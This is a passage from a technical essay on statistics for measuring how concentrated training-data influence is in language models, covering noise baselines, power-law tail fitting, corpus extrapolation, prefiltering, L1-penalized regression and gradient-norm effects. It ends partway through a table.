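Suppose every score is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Among the positive scores, those more than t standard deviations above zero hold a fraction exp(−t²/2) of their sum. One percent of the positive scores are above t = 2.576, so the top 1 percent hold exp(−3.32), or about 3.6 percent. This share doesn't depend on the size of the noise, which cancels out.

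The table compares this baseline with the million-document example. Each column contains one million positive scores.

| Statistic | Equal scores | Gaussian noise | Example with 100 high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-100 share | 0.01% | 0.05% | 20% |
| Top 1 percent share | 1% | 3.6% | 20.8% |
| Documents needed for half the influence | 500,000 | 239,000 | 375,000 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
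| Effective number by entropy (N₁) | 1,000,000 | 753,000 | 261,000 |
| Effective number by squared shares (N₂) | 1,000,000 | 637,000 | 2,500 |
| L2/L1 ratio | 0.0010 | 0.0013 | 0.0200 |

The Gini coefficient is twice as high for pure noise as for the example in which 100 documents hold a fifth of the influence. The number of documents needed for half the influence also makes the noise look more concentrated, but all the other statistics make the example look more concentrated. The Lorenz curves of the two columns cross because the example has a far steeper top but its remaining 999,900 scores are all equal, whereas the noise is uneven throughout. The Gini coefficient adds up inequality over the whole ranking, and 100 documents are only 0.01 percent of it.

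The Gini coefficient is therefore a poor choice for judging whether a handful of documents stands out from an enormous corpus. This doesn't contradict Hurley and Rickard, whose criteria describe how a measure should respond to particular changes and don't determine which of two crossing curves is more concentrated. The plain count of positive scores is even worse, because noise alone makes about half the candidate set positive. Hurley and Rickard also consider a count of nonzero values completely inappropriate for noisy data.

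The base of the percentage also matters. If the top 1 percent is 1 percent of all documents, and half the scores are negative, pure noise gives a share of 6.7 percent instead of 3.6. Grosse and colleagues refer to the top percent of sequences in their scan, which suggests that 6.7 percent is the right baseline. Their shares range from 12 percent, less than twice this baseline, to 52 percent, almost eight times it.

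Real noise may also be more uneven than a single Gaussian. Suppose the errors are ten times larger for one document in a hundred, perhaps because those documents have unusually large gradients. The top 1 percent of positive scores would then hold about 9.7 percent of the total, and the top 1 percent of all documents about 12.8 percent. The 12.8 percent figure is slightly above the lowest share that Grosse and colleagues report, even though this example contains no real influence. A result should therefore clearly exceed the Gaussian figure, but exceeding it is only weak evidence that the top documents matter.

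### Which statistics to report together

No single number can describe both the top of the ranking and the rest of it, but a short set can:

- The number of documents scored, the number with positive scores, and the positive, negative and net totals in nats. Without these, a reader can't reconstruct the base of a percentage or tell a large share of something tiny from a large effect.
- The top-k share at several points, including at least one count and one percentage, such as the top 100 documents and the top 1 percent. The noise baseline should use the same base. A plot of the whole Lorenz curve is better still if its horizontal axis is stretched near the top, since on an ordinary axis the top 100 of a million documents are invisible.
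- Both effective numbers, N₁ and N₂. If they are close, most of the influence comes from documents of similar importance. If N₁ is far larger, as in the million-document example, a small group stands out from a broad background.
- The same figures after merging near-duplicates, with the rule used to merge them.

The L2/L1 ratio adds no information to N₂. The Gini coefficient is useful mainly for comparison with earlier work, and only if it is clear whether the calculation includes zeros.

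Each of these statistics describes a single query. To summarize several samples, Jost advises ecologists to average the underlying entropies and then convert the result to an effective number, and the same method can be used for queries. For two queries with N₁ of 10 and 100,000, averaging the effective numbers directly gives about 50,000, which describes neither query and obscures that one of them is concentrated. Averaging the entropies first gives 1,000. This average still doesn't show how much the queries differ, so the range over queries should appear next to it.

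## Fitting the tail and extrapolating from a sample of the corpus

Top shares and effective numbers describe only the documents that someone has scored, usually a small part of the corpus. To estimate how high the scores go in the rest, researchers fit a curve to the top of the ranking and extend it. The usual choice is a power law. Above a threshold x_min, the fraction of the scores that exceed x is then

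(x / x_min)^(−a)

where a is the tail exponent.

### Fitting and testing the curve

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out a procedure that Grosse and colleagues partly follow. The first step is to choose a threshold above which to fit the power law, since few real distributions follow one across their whole range. A threshold that is too low biases the exponent by including scores that don't follow the power law, while one that is too high discards usable scores. Clauset and colleagues try many thresholds, fit a power law above each one, and measure the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fit, called the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. They keep the threshold that makes this distance smallest. In their simulations, this worked well with about 1,000 or more values above the threshold. Grosse and colleagues instead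 took the top 500 scores for every query, which is simpler but may set the threshold too low for some queries and too high for others.

Maximum likelihood then gives the exponent that makes the observed scores most probable. For n scores above the threshold, it is

a = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

This is the Hill estimator. Suppose the threshold is 0.010 nats and the scores above it are 0.011, 0.013, 0.016, 0.022 and 0.050. The logarithms of their ratios to the threshold add up to 3.23, so a is 5/3.23, or 1.55. The standard error is roughly a/√n, which is 0.69 here, so five scores are far too few. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50. With 500 scores, the standard error is 0.05 for an exponent of 1.1 and 0.09 for an exponent of 2.1. These errors assume that the scores are independent, and a cluster of near-duplicates violates that assumption.

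The formula returns an exponent for any set of scores, whether or not they follow a power law. *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (2019) points out that, for a given threshold, the fit depends only on the geometric mean of the data. Two tails with very different shapes can therefore produce the same fitted exponent.

The simulation test behind the p-values for the eight queries of 2023 addresses this problem, provided that the researcher fits a separate curve to each synthetic sample. Fitting a curve to the real scores reduces their distance from it, and the distances for the synthetic samples must be reduced in the same way. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, by Goldstein, Morris and Yen, explains that the standard tables for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test don't account for this reduction, so a researcher who uses them rejects the power law too rarely. The paper's corrected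 table covers power laws on whole numbers, so influence scores need their own simulations. About 2,500 synthetic samples give a p-value accurate to roughly 0.01.

A high p-value is weak evidence for a power law when the tail contains few scores. When Clauset and colleagues drew 100 or fewer values from each of a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, the average p-value didn't rule out a power law for any of them. With several queries, some low p-values can also occur by chance. If all eight tails had been true power laws, a threshold of 0.1 would still have rejected about one of them. But p-values of 0.01 for two of them, as found for "objective" and "water", would have been very unlikely.

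The last step is to compare the power law with other distributions. For each score, one subtracts the logarithm of its probability density under the alternative distribution from the logarithm of its density under the power law. If the sum of these differences is positive, the power law fits better. The spread of the individual differences shows whether the sign of the sum could be due to chance.

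The lognormal, in which the logarithm of the score follows a bell curve, is especially hard to rule out. Clauset and colleagues examined 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, including city populations and solar flares. They ruled out the power law for seven but the lognormal for only one. Grosse and colleagues found that a power law fits best for most queries, but the six other distributions they tested, including the exponential and the Weibull, didn't include the lognormal, so it remains possible. A lognormal is plausible because an influence score is a product of several quantities, such as the length of the document gradient and its alignment with the query. Products of many independent factors tend toward a lognormal, although an influence score may have too few factors for this to apply.

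### Straight lines and regression on ranks

A straight line on a log-log plot of the fraction of scores above x is weak evidence for a power law, because other distributions can look straight too. Clauset and colleagues plotted 100 values from each of their three distributions, and all three plots looked roughly straight. Each point counts all the values above it, so neighboring points share most of their data and the plot looks smoother than the data are. A high r², the fraction of the variance a fitted line accounts for, is also weak evidence, because a line can account for most of the variance even when the distribution isn't a power law.

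Estimating the exponent from the slope of such a line is also unreliable. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with a = 1.5 and compared several methods. The results below are for continuous data, converted to a.

| Method | Estimate of a | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Line through a histogram with equal bins | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Line through a histogram with widening bins | 0.19 | 0.02 |
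| Line through the ranks | 1.4869 | 0.0003 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.50 | 0.02 |

The histogram methods give estimates far from the true value, and Goldstein and colleagues found large errors for similar methods on whole-number data. Regression on ranks comes much closer, but it still misses the true value by more than 40 times its stated error. The usual formula for that error assumes that the points are independent, but ranked points are not.

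Regression on ranks also gives too much weight to the first few documents. On a logarithmic axis, ranks 1 to 10 take up as much space as ranks 50 to 500. Suppose 500 scores lie exactly on a power law with a = 2.1, and an error multiplies the highest score by ten. The Hill estimate falls from 2.10 to 2.08, while the regression estimate falls to about 1.99.

*Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024) defends a modified regression. This method forces the line to equal 1 at the threshold, because otherwise the line usually doesn't describe a valid distribution, and then corrects the slope for bias. The paper also cites Gabaix and Ibragimov's proposal to subtract one half from each rank before fitting. With these changes, regression can be a useful check on the Hill estimate, but the ordinary error formula still doesn't apply.

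### Converting between exponents

The same tail can have three different numbers attached to it, depending on what the researcher plots.

| Number | What it describes | Relation to a | Value for a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival exponent | How fast the fraction of scores above x falls | a | 1.5 |
| Density exponent | How fast the density of scores at x falls | a + 1 | 2.5 |
| Rank slope | How log score changes with log rank | −1/a | −0.67 |

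Clauset and colleagues use the density exponent, whereas the tail exponent a in the formulas here is the survival exponent.

The formula printed by Grosse and colleagues uses a survival exponent, but the infinite standard deviations they report are consistent only with a density exponent. Those infinite values follow from the paper's rule that the nth moment is infinite when the exponent is below n + 1. For a survival exponent, the nth moment is infinite only when the exponent is n or less.

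The density convention seems more likely. The paper requires the exponent to be above 1, which is necessary for a density exponent but not for a survival exponent. Its test also comes from Clauset and colleagues, who use density exponents. Neither point is conclusive, and the choice changes a by 1, about ten times the standard error of a fit to 500 scores.

To see how much this matters, suppose that all the positive scores, not just the highest, followed a power law. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, show that the top fraction q would then hold a share of q^((a−1)/a). The three exponents in the 2023 paper give the following illustrative shares.

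| Query | Printed exponent | Top 1 percent share if it is a density exponent | Top 1 percent share if it is a survival exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| paperclips_large | 2.1 | 66% (a = 1.1) | 9% (a = 2.1) |
| shutdown | 2.28 | 37% (a = 1.28) | 8% (a = 2.28) |
| water | 2.57 | 19% (a = 1.57) | 6% (a = 2.57) |

These are not estimates of the real shares, because the fits cover only the top 0.01 percent of scores.

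Anyone with the raw scores could check which convention applies by comparing the fifth-highest of the 500 scores with the lowest. The ratio should be about 66 if a is 1.1 and about 9 if a is 2.1.

### From a random sample to the corpus

Suppose a scan covers 5 million sequences drawn at random from a corpus of 2 billion (about a trillion tokens), or one sequence in 400. Some results for the whole corpus can be estimated without fitting a curve. For example, if 500 sequences in the sample score above some value, about 200,000 in the corpus do.

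However, the sample misses most of the highest-scoring sequences in the corpus. It has a 1 in 400 chance of including the top sequence and a 78 percent chance of including none of the top 100. On average, the highest-scoring sequence in the sample ranks about 400th in the corpus.

If the power law continues beyond the sample, the expected highest score grows in proportion to the number of sequences raised to the power 1/a. Going from 5 million sequences to 2 billion therefore multiplies it by 400^(1/a). The table compares this growth with the growth under a lognormal that gives the same Hill estimate for the top 500 scores.

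| Hill estimate | Growth of the highest score under a power law | Growth under the lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 230 times | about 50 times |
| 2.1 | about 17 times | about 8 times |

The two curves would be hard to tell apart in the sample, because the slope of the lognormal on a log-log plot steepens by only about a third across the top 500 scores. Clauset and colleagues warn that distributions that fit the observed data equally well can give enormously different extrapolations.

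The finding that no sequence scored above 1 nat for any of the eight queries therefore applies only to the sample. Even if 1,200 sequences in this illustrative corpus scored above 1 nat, a random sample of 5 million would still have a 5 percent chance of missing them all. This calculation doesn't assume a power law.

A power-law fit gives a more specific estimate. Suppose the fitted curve predicts one sequence above 0.1 nats in the sample, and so 400 in the corpus. For the corpus, it then predicts about 32 sequences above 1 nat if a is 1.1, and about 3 if a is 2.1. A few documents might therefore each have a large effect on the completion even though the scan found none. This would be consistent with the finding that many other documents also contribute.

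Extrapolating from the fitted curve is safer than multiplying the highest observed score, because that score varies widely from one sample to the next. If a is 1.1, the highest scores in the middle 90 percent of samples span a factor of 40. Grosse and colleagues also relied on fitted power laws to estimate that 5 million unfiltered sequences are enough for most queries, so their estimate is less reliable for a query such as "water", where the power law failed the test.

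Sampling also hides duplicates. A text with 400 copies in the corpus appears about once in the sample, where it looks unique. Merging near-duplicates within the sample can't correct this, so the researcher has to search the whole corpus for copies of the top sequences. All of these calculations require the candidates to be a random sample, so they don't apply if, for example, a search selected the candidates for their similarity to the query.

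### Why sampled shares are too low

Taleb and Douady prove that, for positive values drawn independently from one distribution, the top 1 percent share in a random sample is on average lower than the share in the corpus, and the bias is larger when the tail is heavier.

For example, suppose the top 1 percent of documents in a typical sample contributes 10 nats and the rest contribute another 10, so the top share is 50 percent. One sample in ten also includes a rare document with a score of 100 nats, which raises the share to 110/120, or 92 percent. The average share over many samples is then about 54 percent. But the top documents contribute an average of 20 nats out of 30, so the true share is 67 percent. The average share is too low because no sample's share can exceed 100 percent, however high the rare document scores, so the one sample that includes it can't make up for the nine that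 miss it.

Taleb and Douady measured the bias in simulations of a pure power law with a = 1.1, where the true top 1 percent share is 65.8 percent.

| Sample size | Average top 1 percent share |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.5% |
| 1 million | 58.1% |
| 10 million | 59.2% |
| 100 million | 60.7% |

In a scan of 5 million sequences, the share falls about 7 percentage points short of 65.8 percent, the share for an infinite population. But a real corpus is finite. If the bias shrinks at the rate Taleb and Douady conjecture, the share in a corpus of 2 billion sequences would be about 62 percent, only about 3 points above the share in the scan. The bias is already weak when a is close to 2. For scans of millions of sequences, it is therefore a smaller problem than the uncertainty about which exponent the 2023 paper reports.

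The bias matters more when comparing scans of different sizes. Scans of 1,000 and a million documents from the same distribution would give average shares of 41 and 58 percent. It also matters when a researcher processes a corpus in separate parts. The top 1 percent of all the scores must total at least as much as the top 1 percent of each part added together, so averaging the parts' shares, weighted by their totals, can understate the combined share but never overstate it. Pooling the scores before computing the share avoids this.

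Taleb and Douady recommend estimating the exponent first and calculating the share from it. This estimate is also biased, because errors in the exponent don't cancel out in the share. At a = 1.5, the formula gives a top 1 percent share of 22 percent. If the true exponent is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the share is either 46 or 13 percent, which averages 30 percent. Reporting the share for a range of plausible exponents is therefore better than using only the best estimate.

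### Upper limits on influence

A power law has no maximum, but a document's effect does, because no probability can exceed 1. Adding a document can raise the log-probability of a completion by at most the completion's current information content, which was 0.22 nats in one earlier example and 13.8 nats in another.

An extrapolation can easily exceed this limit. Starting from 0.1 nats in the sample, the power law with a = 1.1 predicts a highest score of about 23 nats in the corpus, which would multiply the probability of the completion by about ten billion. Most short answers are already too probable for such an increase to be possible, but the probability of a long answer is a product over many tokens and can be small enough to allow it.

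The influence score can exceed the limit because its formula assumes that the effect grows linearly. A score above the limit overstates the real effect. The score has a separate ceiling of |q||d| / (Nλ), where |q| and |d| are the lengths of the two gradients, N is the number of training documents and λ is the damping constant.

An upper limit on scores makes the end of a log-log plot bend downward, but the bend is visible only if the sample includes scores high enough to reach it. If the highest score in a scan is 0.1 nats, the scan can't show whether there is a limit at 1 nat. Such bends are common in other fields. Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with an exponential cut-off, which eventually falls faster than a pure power law, was clearly the better fit for almost a dozen of their 24 data sets.

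A limit affects some extrapolations more than others. Suppose again that a is 1.1 and that 400 sequences in the corpus score above 0.1 nats. A limit of 1 nat reduces the predicted number above 0.5 nats from 68 to about 40, and the predicted highest score from 23 nats to at most 1. Predicting the number of moderately influential documents is therefore safer than predicting the highest score.

An upper limit on the scores can also lower the top share. If all the positive scores followed a power law with a = 1.1, a limit at 10,000 times the smallest score would reduce the top 1 percent share from 66 to 43 percent. With a = 2.1, the share would stay at 9 percent. With a = 1.1, a scan of 5 million sequences would include more than 200 scores in the upper half of the allowed range, so the share in the sample would be quite close to 43 percent. The formula for a power law without a limit would still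 give 66 percent, so the share in the sample would be the better estimate.

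## Concentration created by prefiltering and sparse regression

Attribution pipelines can make diffuse influence look concentrated in two ways. Many score only a shortlist of documents that resemble the query, rather than a random sample, which would have roughly the same mix of scores as the whole corpus. Some compute the scores with a regression that sets most of them to exactly zero.

### Filters that select for resemblance

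Because every score needs a gradient, researchers often choose the candidate set with a filter that takes little compute. One such filter, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), weights each word in a document by how often it occurs there, multiplied by the logarithm of its rarity in the corpus. A word that occurs in one document in a thousand has a rarity factor of ln 1,000, or 6.9, while a word in every document has a factor of zero. The filter keeps the documents whose weighted words best match those of the query. BM25, a related formula, reduces the weight of repeated occurrences and corrects for document length.

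An embedding filter uses a neural network to convert each text into a vector and keeps the texts whose vectors are closest to the query's. It can match a paraphrase that shares no words with the query, but it still selects documents with a similar subject or phrasing.

A document can influence an output without resembling the query. A worked calculation may teach the model a method that it later applies to different numbers, and millions of ordinary pages may each contribute a little to its grammar. A filter is likely to drop most of these documents.

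Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, compared resemblance with influence in a language model of 300 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on short abstracts, each labeled with the facts it states, and then searched for the abstracts behind the model's correct answers. BM25 was better than their own gradient-based method, also called TRAK, at finding abstracts that state the fact. But when they retrained the model without the abstracts each method had picked, accuracy fell by 34 percent for TRAK's choices and only 10 percent for BM25's. Removing the abstracts labeled as stating the fact lowered it by 12 percent. TRAK's choices may have mattered more because the model learned from sentences of the same form. A sentence saying that people from Bulgaria are Bulgarian could help it answer that people from Korea are Korean, but a search for "Korea" would probably miss that sentence.

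A close match can also have little effect. Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned models on text that included several dozen mathematics problems, each repeated 100 times. An embedding model ranked a copy among the ten nearest documents for 90 percent of the problems the models had memorized and 94 percent of those they had not memorized.

### How a filter raises the share

In the million-document example, 100 strong documents hold 20 percent of the positive influence. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter keeps 10,000 documents, including all 100 strong ones. The strong documents still contribute 5 nats, but the weak documents' contribution falls from 20 nats to 0.2 because only 9,900 of them remain. The top-100 share rises to 96 percent, and the effective number by entropy (N₁) falls from 261,000 to about 140. The filter leaves the remaining documents' scores unchanged but removes almost four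 fifths of the positive influence from the total.

A high share doesn't show that the filter found the right documents either. If the filter kept only 50 of the 100 strong documents, the top-100 share would still be 93 percent.

Grosse and colleagues estimate that, for most queries, searching 5 million unfiltered sequences is enough to match the top ten from a TF-IDF shortlist. This suggests that the filter missed many influential sequences. At a rate of ten in 5 million, the illustrative corpus of 2 billion sequences would contain about 4,000 that are as influential as the shortlist's top ten. Even if the filter had searched that whole corpus, its top ten would be only ten of those 4,000.

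Filtering can also distort comparisons between types of query. TF-IDF probably works well for a question that contains a rare name and badly for one about arithmetic, where the useful documents may contain different numbers. A difference in measured concentration between the two could then reflect how well the filter suits each question.

### Why an L1 penalty produces zeros

Regression can create sparsity without any filter. The datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues give a coefficient to all 50,000 training images, but the regression penalizes large coefficients. It minimizes

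(1/m) Σᵢ (w·zᵢ − fᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here m is the number of classifiers, and zᵢ is a list of ones and zeros showing which images classifier i was trained on. The output fᵢ is that classifier's margin on the test image, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The coefficients w are the influence scores. The last term is the L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute value of each coefficient, and λ sets its strength.

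The researchers call the penalty a sparsity prior because they expected a prediction wouldn't depend on every training example. They chose λ for each test image based on how well the fitted coefficients predicted the outputs of a separate set of classifiers.

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see when the columns of the membership table are uncorrelated and have unit length. Let bⱼ be the coefficient that ordinary least squares would give document j. If we multiply the squared error by ½ for convenience and drop a constant, the objective becomes

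Σⱼ [ ½ (wⱼ − bⱼ)² + λ |wⱼ| ]

Each document now has its own minimization problem:

1. For positive wⱼ, the slope of the bracket is wⱼ − bⱼ + λ. It is zero at wⱼ = bⱼ − λ, which is positive only if bⱼ is greater than λ.
2. For negative wⱼ, the slope is zero at wⱼ = bⱼ + λ, which is negative only if bⱼ is less than −λ.
3. If bⱼ lies between −λ and λ, any move away from zero adds more to the penalty than it takes off the error. The best value is exactly zero.

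This rule, called soft-thresholding, moves every coefficient toward zero by λ and sets those smaller than λ in magnitude to zero. The illustrative table below applies it to the scores from the ten-document example, counting only positive scores.

| Penalty λ (nats) | Query A: documents left | Query A: top share | Query B: documents left | Query B: top share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 60% | 8 | 14% |
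| 0.05 | 3 | 75% | 8 | 15% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 83% | 8 | 20% |
| 0.125 | 2 | 86% | 3 | 60% |

With a penalty of 0.125, query B looks as concentrated as query A does without a penalty. The top share rises even while all eight documents remain, because subtracting the same amount from each score removes a larger fraction of the small scores.

### How TRAK and STRIDE set the number of documents

TRAK estimates scores from gradients, then applies soft-thresholding to them. Park and colleagues set the threshold to keep exactly k nonzero scores per test example, using the same k throughout a dataset. For CIFAR-10, they selected k by testing how well the scores predicted the outputs of trained models. For ImageNet, they used 1,000 because each class has about 1,300 training images. Because the number of training examples with nonzero scores is a setting, we can't use it to tell whether one query depends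 on more examples than another.

The justification for this step was the earlier datamodels finding that influence is often sparse. That finding came from an L1 regression, though the researchers had tuned its penalty on separate classifiers.

STRIDE, Dagli and colleagues' method, relies more heavily on the penalty. It assigns each document to 10 of 1,000 random subsets. For each subset, it avoids retraining by learning a small correction to the model's internal activations that imitates the effect of training on that subset. Applying each correction to a query gives a change in loss, and a regression with an L1 penalty divides the 1,000 changes among the documents.

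In the largest setting, this regression has 1,000 measurements and about 11.4 million unknown scores. Such a problem always has an optimal solution with at most 1,000 nonzero scores. The method can therefore assign nonzero scores to fewer than 0.01 percent of documents, regardless of how influence is actually distributed.

The penalty is also strong. For each query, the researchers set it at 80 percent of the smallest value that would make every score zero. If the documents were uncorrelated, only those with a least-squares coefficient above 80 percent of the largest one would keep a nonzero score.

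For pretrained models of four sizes, the median number of documents with nonzero coefficients per query was 54, 53, 56 and 56. The count barely changed, although the largest model's training text was almost seven times as long as the smallest's. Each prediction might depend on about 50 documents, but we would also expect a stable count if the L1 penalty and the number of subsets determined it. The paper attributes the sparsity to the L1 penalty.

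Elsewhere, the paper supports the sparsity assumption by showing that STRIDE's scores for image classifiers are highly concentrated. This argument is circular because the regression that produced those scores already assumed sparsity.

For fine-tuned models, the median count was between 16,732 and 80,672, and the paper suggests that fine-tuning data has a broader influence on each prediction. But the paper's listed settings use only 1,000 subsets, so a solution with at most 1,000 nonzero coefficients would meet the regression's objective at least as well. The counts depend partly on which solution the solver reached, so they are weak evidence of broader influence.

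### What happens to duplicates

An L1 penalty can hide a duplicated text completely. Suppose again that query A's top document exists as 100 duplicates with a score of 0.006 each, and that each duplicate enters the random subsets independently. A penalty of 0.01 sets all 100 scores to zero, which removes 60 percent of the positive influence. The document with a score of 0.20 then appears to hold 58 percent of the remaining positive influence, up from 20 percent.

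If related documents tend to enter the same subsets, however, the regression cannot easily separate their effects, and the L1 penalty tends to assign the estimated influence to one of them. This happens, for example, when an experimenter samples whole websites but scores individual pages.

In this illustrative example, two documents each have a true effect of 0.5, and their membership columns have unit length and a correlation of 0.9. By chance, the first column matches the measured outputs slightly better than the second, with inner products of 0.97 and 0.93. The results below use an L1 penalty of 0.776, which is 80 percent of 0.97. The fourth row uses ridge regression, which instead penalizes half the sum of the squared coefficients.

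| Method | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| L1 penalty | 0.19 | 0 |
| Ridge penalty | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The L1 fit gives the first document a weight of 0.97 − 0.776, or 0.19, where 0.776 is the penalty. Because the two documents' columns are so similar, this weight also reduces the second document's remaining match with the outputs from 0.93 to 0.76. That is below the penalty, so the second document's weight stays at zero.

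If the two columns are identical, the L1 penalty is the same however the fit divides the credit between them, so the result depends on the solver. The ridge penalty is smallest when they share the credit equally. *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) describes the elastic net, which combines both penalties. The elastic net still sets some coefficients to zero but treats correlated variables more as a group.

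Correlation can also arise by chance when documents far outnumber subsets. Dagli and colleagues prove that an L1 fit recovers a sparse set of scores exactly if the subsets overlap little enough and the measurements are noiseless. With 10 subsets per document, their condition allows any two documents to share at most three. If 11.4 million documents were each assigned at random to 10 of 1,000 subsets, each would share four or more with about a dozen others. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this design, although recovery may still work for many queries.

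### What accurate predictions can show

Assuming sparsity is reasonable because, with 1,000 measurements and 11.4 million unknowns, infinitely many sets of scores fit the measurements equally well, and the researcher needs some assumption to choose between them. If only k of n documents matter, the number of subsets required grows in proportion to k ln(n/k). Dagli and colleagues calculate this value as about 617 when k is 50, leaving out an unknown constant factor. When k is 10,000, it is about 70,000. Assuming sparsity therefore makes the calculation feasible, but 1,000 subsets would be too few to recover a diffuse pattern of influence.

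Researchers can also test the scores by training models on new random subsets and adding up the scores of the examples in each subset. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these sums and the models' actual outputs. Park and colleagues found that soft-thresholding improved the LDS for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not for two tasks with two classes each. They suggest that outputs depend on fewer examples when there are more classes. Thresholding could also have helped by removing noise, so the improvement doesn't prove that the discarded examples had no influence.

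STRIDE's average LDS for pretrained models was between 0.16 and 0.18, higher than any other method's in the comparison, but this still leaves most of the variation in the outputs unexplained. The evidence for datamodels is much stronger. On new random halves of the data, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was above 0.99.

Even a correlation that high wouldn't establish that influence is sparse. As an illustration, if the effects of the million documents in the earlier example add up and each model trains on a random half, about half of the 999,900 weak documents are present every time. Their combined contribution therefore stays close to 10 nats, with a standard deviation of only about 0.01 nats. The contribution of the 100 strong documents has a standard deviation of 0.25 nats. A regression could give every weak document a score of zero, include the 10 nats in its constant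 term, and still predict the outputs with a correlation of 0.999, even though it would leave out 80 percent of the influence.

The test scores a method on how well it explains differences between subsets. When the subsets are random and of equal size, many small effects add up to about the same total in each subset, so they explain little of those differences. Subsets of different sizes are more informative. If the models trained on a tenth of the documents instead of half, the weak documents would contribute 2 nats instead of 10, and the sparse regression's predictions would be about 8 nats too high. A real model wouldn't respond so linearly, but a large error of this kind would be a reason to doubt the sparse fit. The comparison has to use the predicted values themselves, because a constant error doesn't change the correlation within one subset size.

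### Checks for sparsity created by the method

One way to check a filter is to score a random sample of the documents it excluded. In the million-document example, a sample of 10,000 from the 990,000 excluded documents would contribute about 0.2 nats. Multiplying by 99 gives an estimate of 19.8 nats for all the excluded documents, and adding this to the total lowers the top-100 share from 96 percent back to 20 percent. Multiplying also magnifies any noise in the sampled scores.

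Such a sample measures diffuse influence well but is unreliable for finding rare documents with strong influence. If the filter had missed 50 of the 100, the sample would have about a 60 percent chance of containing none of those 50.

Changing the size of the filter is another check. The illustrative figures below assume that every version keeps all 100 strong documents.

| Documents kept | Positive influence kept (nats) | Top-100 share | N₁ |
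|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 99.6% | 103 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 96% | 140 |
| 100,000 | 7.0 | 71% | 1,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 25.0 | 20% | 261,000 |

The random sample of excluded documents would reveal the problem at either filter size. Someone who saw only the first two rows might conclude that the filter was large enough, because those rows look stable.

For a sparse regression, the equivalent check is to vary the penalty λ and plot the number of documents with nonzero scores against prediction accuracy on new subsets. If accuracy is nearly the same with 50 documents as with 5,000, the data don't determine how many documents are influential. Refitting the selected documents without a penalty also helps, because it removes the distortion caused by subtracting λ from every score.

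A ridge fit to the same measurements shows how much of the concentration depends on the L1 penalty. When the columns are uncorrelated, ridge regression shrinks every coefficient by the same factor, so it creates no zeros and leaves all the shares unchanged. With far fewer subsets than documents, however, it spreads one document's influence over the many others that share its subsets, which can make concentrated influence look diffuse. If the two fits predict new subsets equally well but give very different top shares, the measurements are compatible with both.

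For small models, retraining more of them can settle the question. *DsDm* notes that ordinary linear regression, without a penalty, converges to the true coefficients of the linear model as the number of retrained models grows. Ilyas and colleagues trained six classifiers for every coefficient, which was feasible because each took only about 17 seconds to train on one GPU.

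## How the estimator and the normalization change the result

Filters and L1 penalties make influence look concentrated by leaving documents out or setting their scores to zero. But even when a method scores every document directly from its gradient, the share of influence held by the top documents depends on how the method weights that gradient. In an example below, 100 documents out of a million hold from 0.02 to 67 percent of the positive influence, depending on the weighting, although the gradients stay the same.

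### Norm and alignment

The influence score combines the query gradient *q*, the inverse curvature and the document gradient *d*. To separate their effects, we can split the inverse curvature evenly between the two gradients. Multiplying each gradient by H^(−1/2) divides its component along every direction by the square root of the curvature there. If q̃ and d̃ are the corrected gradients, the score is

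s = (1/N) · |q̃| · |d̃| · cos(q̃, d̃)

The first two factors after 1/N are norms, or lengths. The last is the alignment, which ranges from −1 to 1 and shows whether training on the document moves the model in a direction that matters for the query. The document norm |d̃| measures how strongly training on the document moves the model, regardless of direction. Its square, divided by N, is the document's self-influence, which is the predicted gain in the log-probability of the document's own text from training on one more copy of it.

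This makes it easy to sort the common normalizations.

| Operation | Ranking for one query | Shares for one query |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the completion's information content | Same | Same |
| Divide by the query norm | Same | Same |
| Divide by the document norm | Changes | Changes |
| Divide by both norms, leaving the alignment | Changes | Changes |

Ruis and colleagues use the first of these to compare queries with completions of different lengths. It affects concentration only if someone pools the scores of several queries before computing a share.

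Document-side normalization is different because each document has its own norm. The table below uses invented numbers for four documents and assumes that |q̃|/N is 1.

| Document | Norm | Alignment | Score (nats) | Share of scores | Share of alignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled product list | 50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50% | 3% |
| Long article on a related subject | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 20% | 6% |
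| Page that states the fact | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 20% | 30% |
| One-line mention | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10% | 61% |

Influence looks concentrated in both rankings, with top shares of 50 and 61 percent, but the garbled list ranks first in one and last in the other.

### Concentration from gradient norms alone

Norms vary because documents differ in length and in how hard they are to predict. Suppose every document has the same alignment with the query, so none is more relevant than another, and the log norms are normally distributed with standard deviation σ (the log-spread). The top 1 percent of documents then hold a share Φ(σ − 2.326) of the total influence, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The effective numbers in this illustrative table are for a million documents.

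| Log-spread | One standard deviation multiplies the norm by | Top 1 percent share | N₁ | N₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 9% | 607,000 | 368,000 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 20% | 325,000 | 105,000 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 37% | 135,000 | 18,000 |

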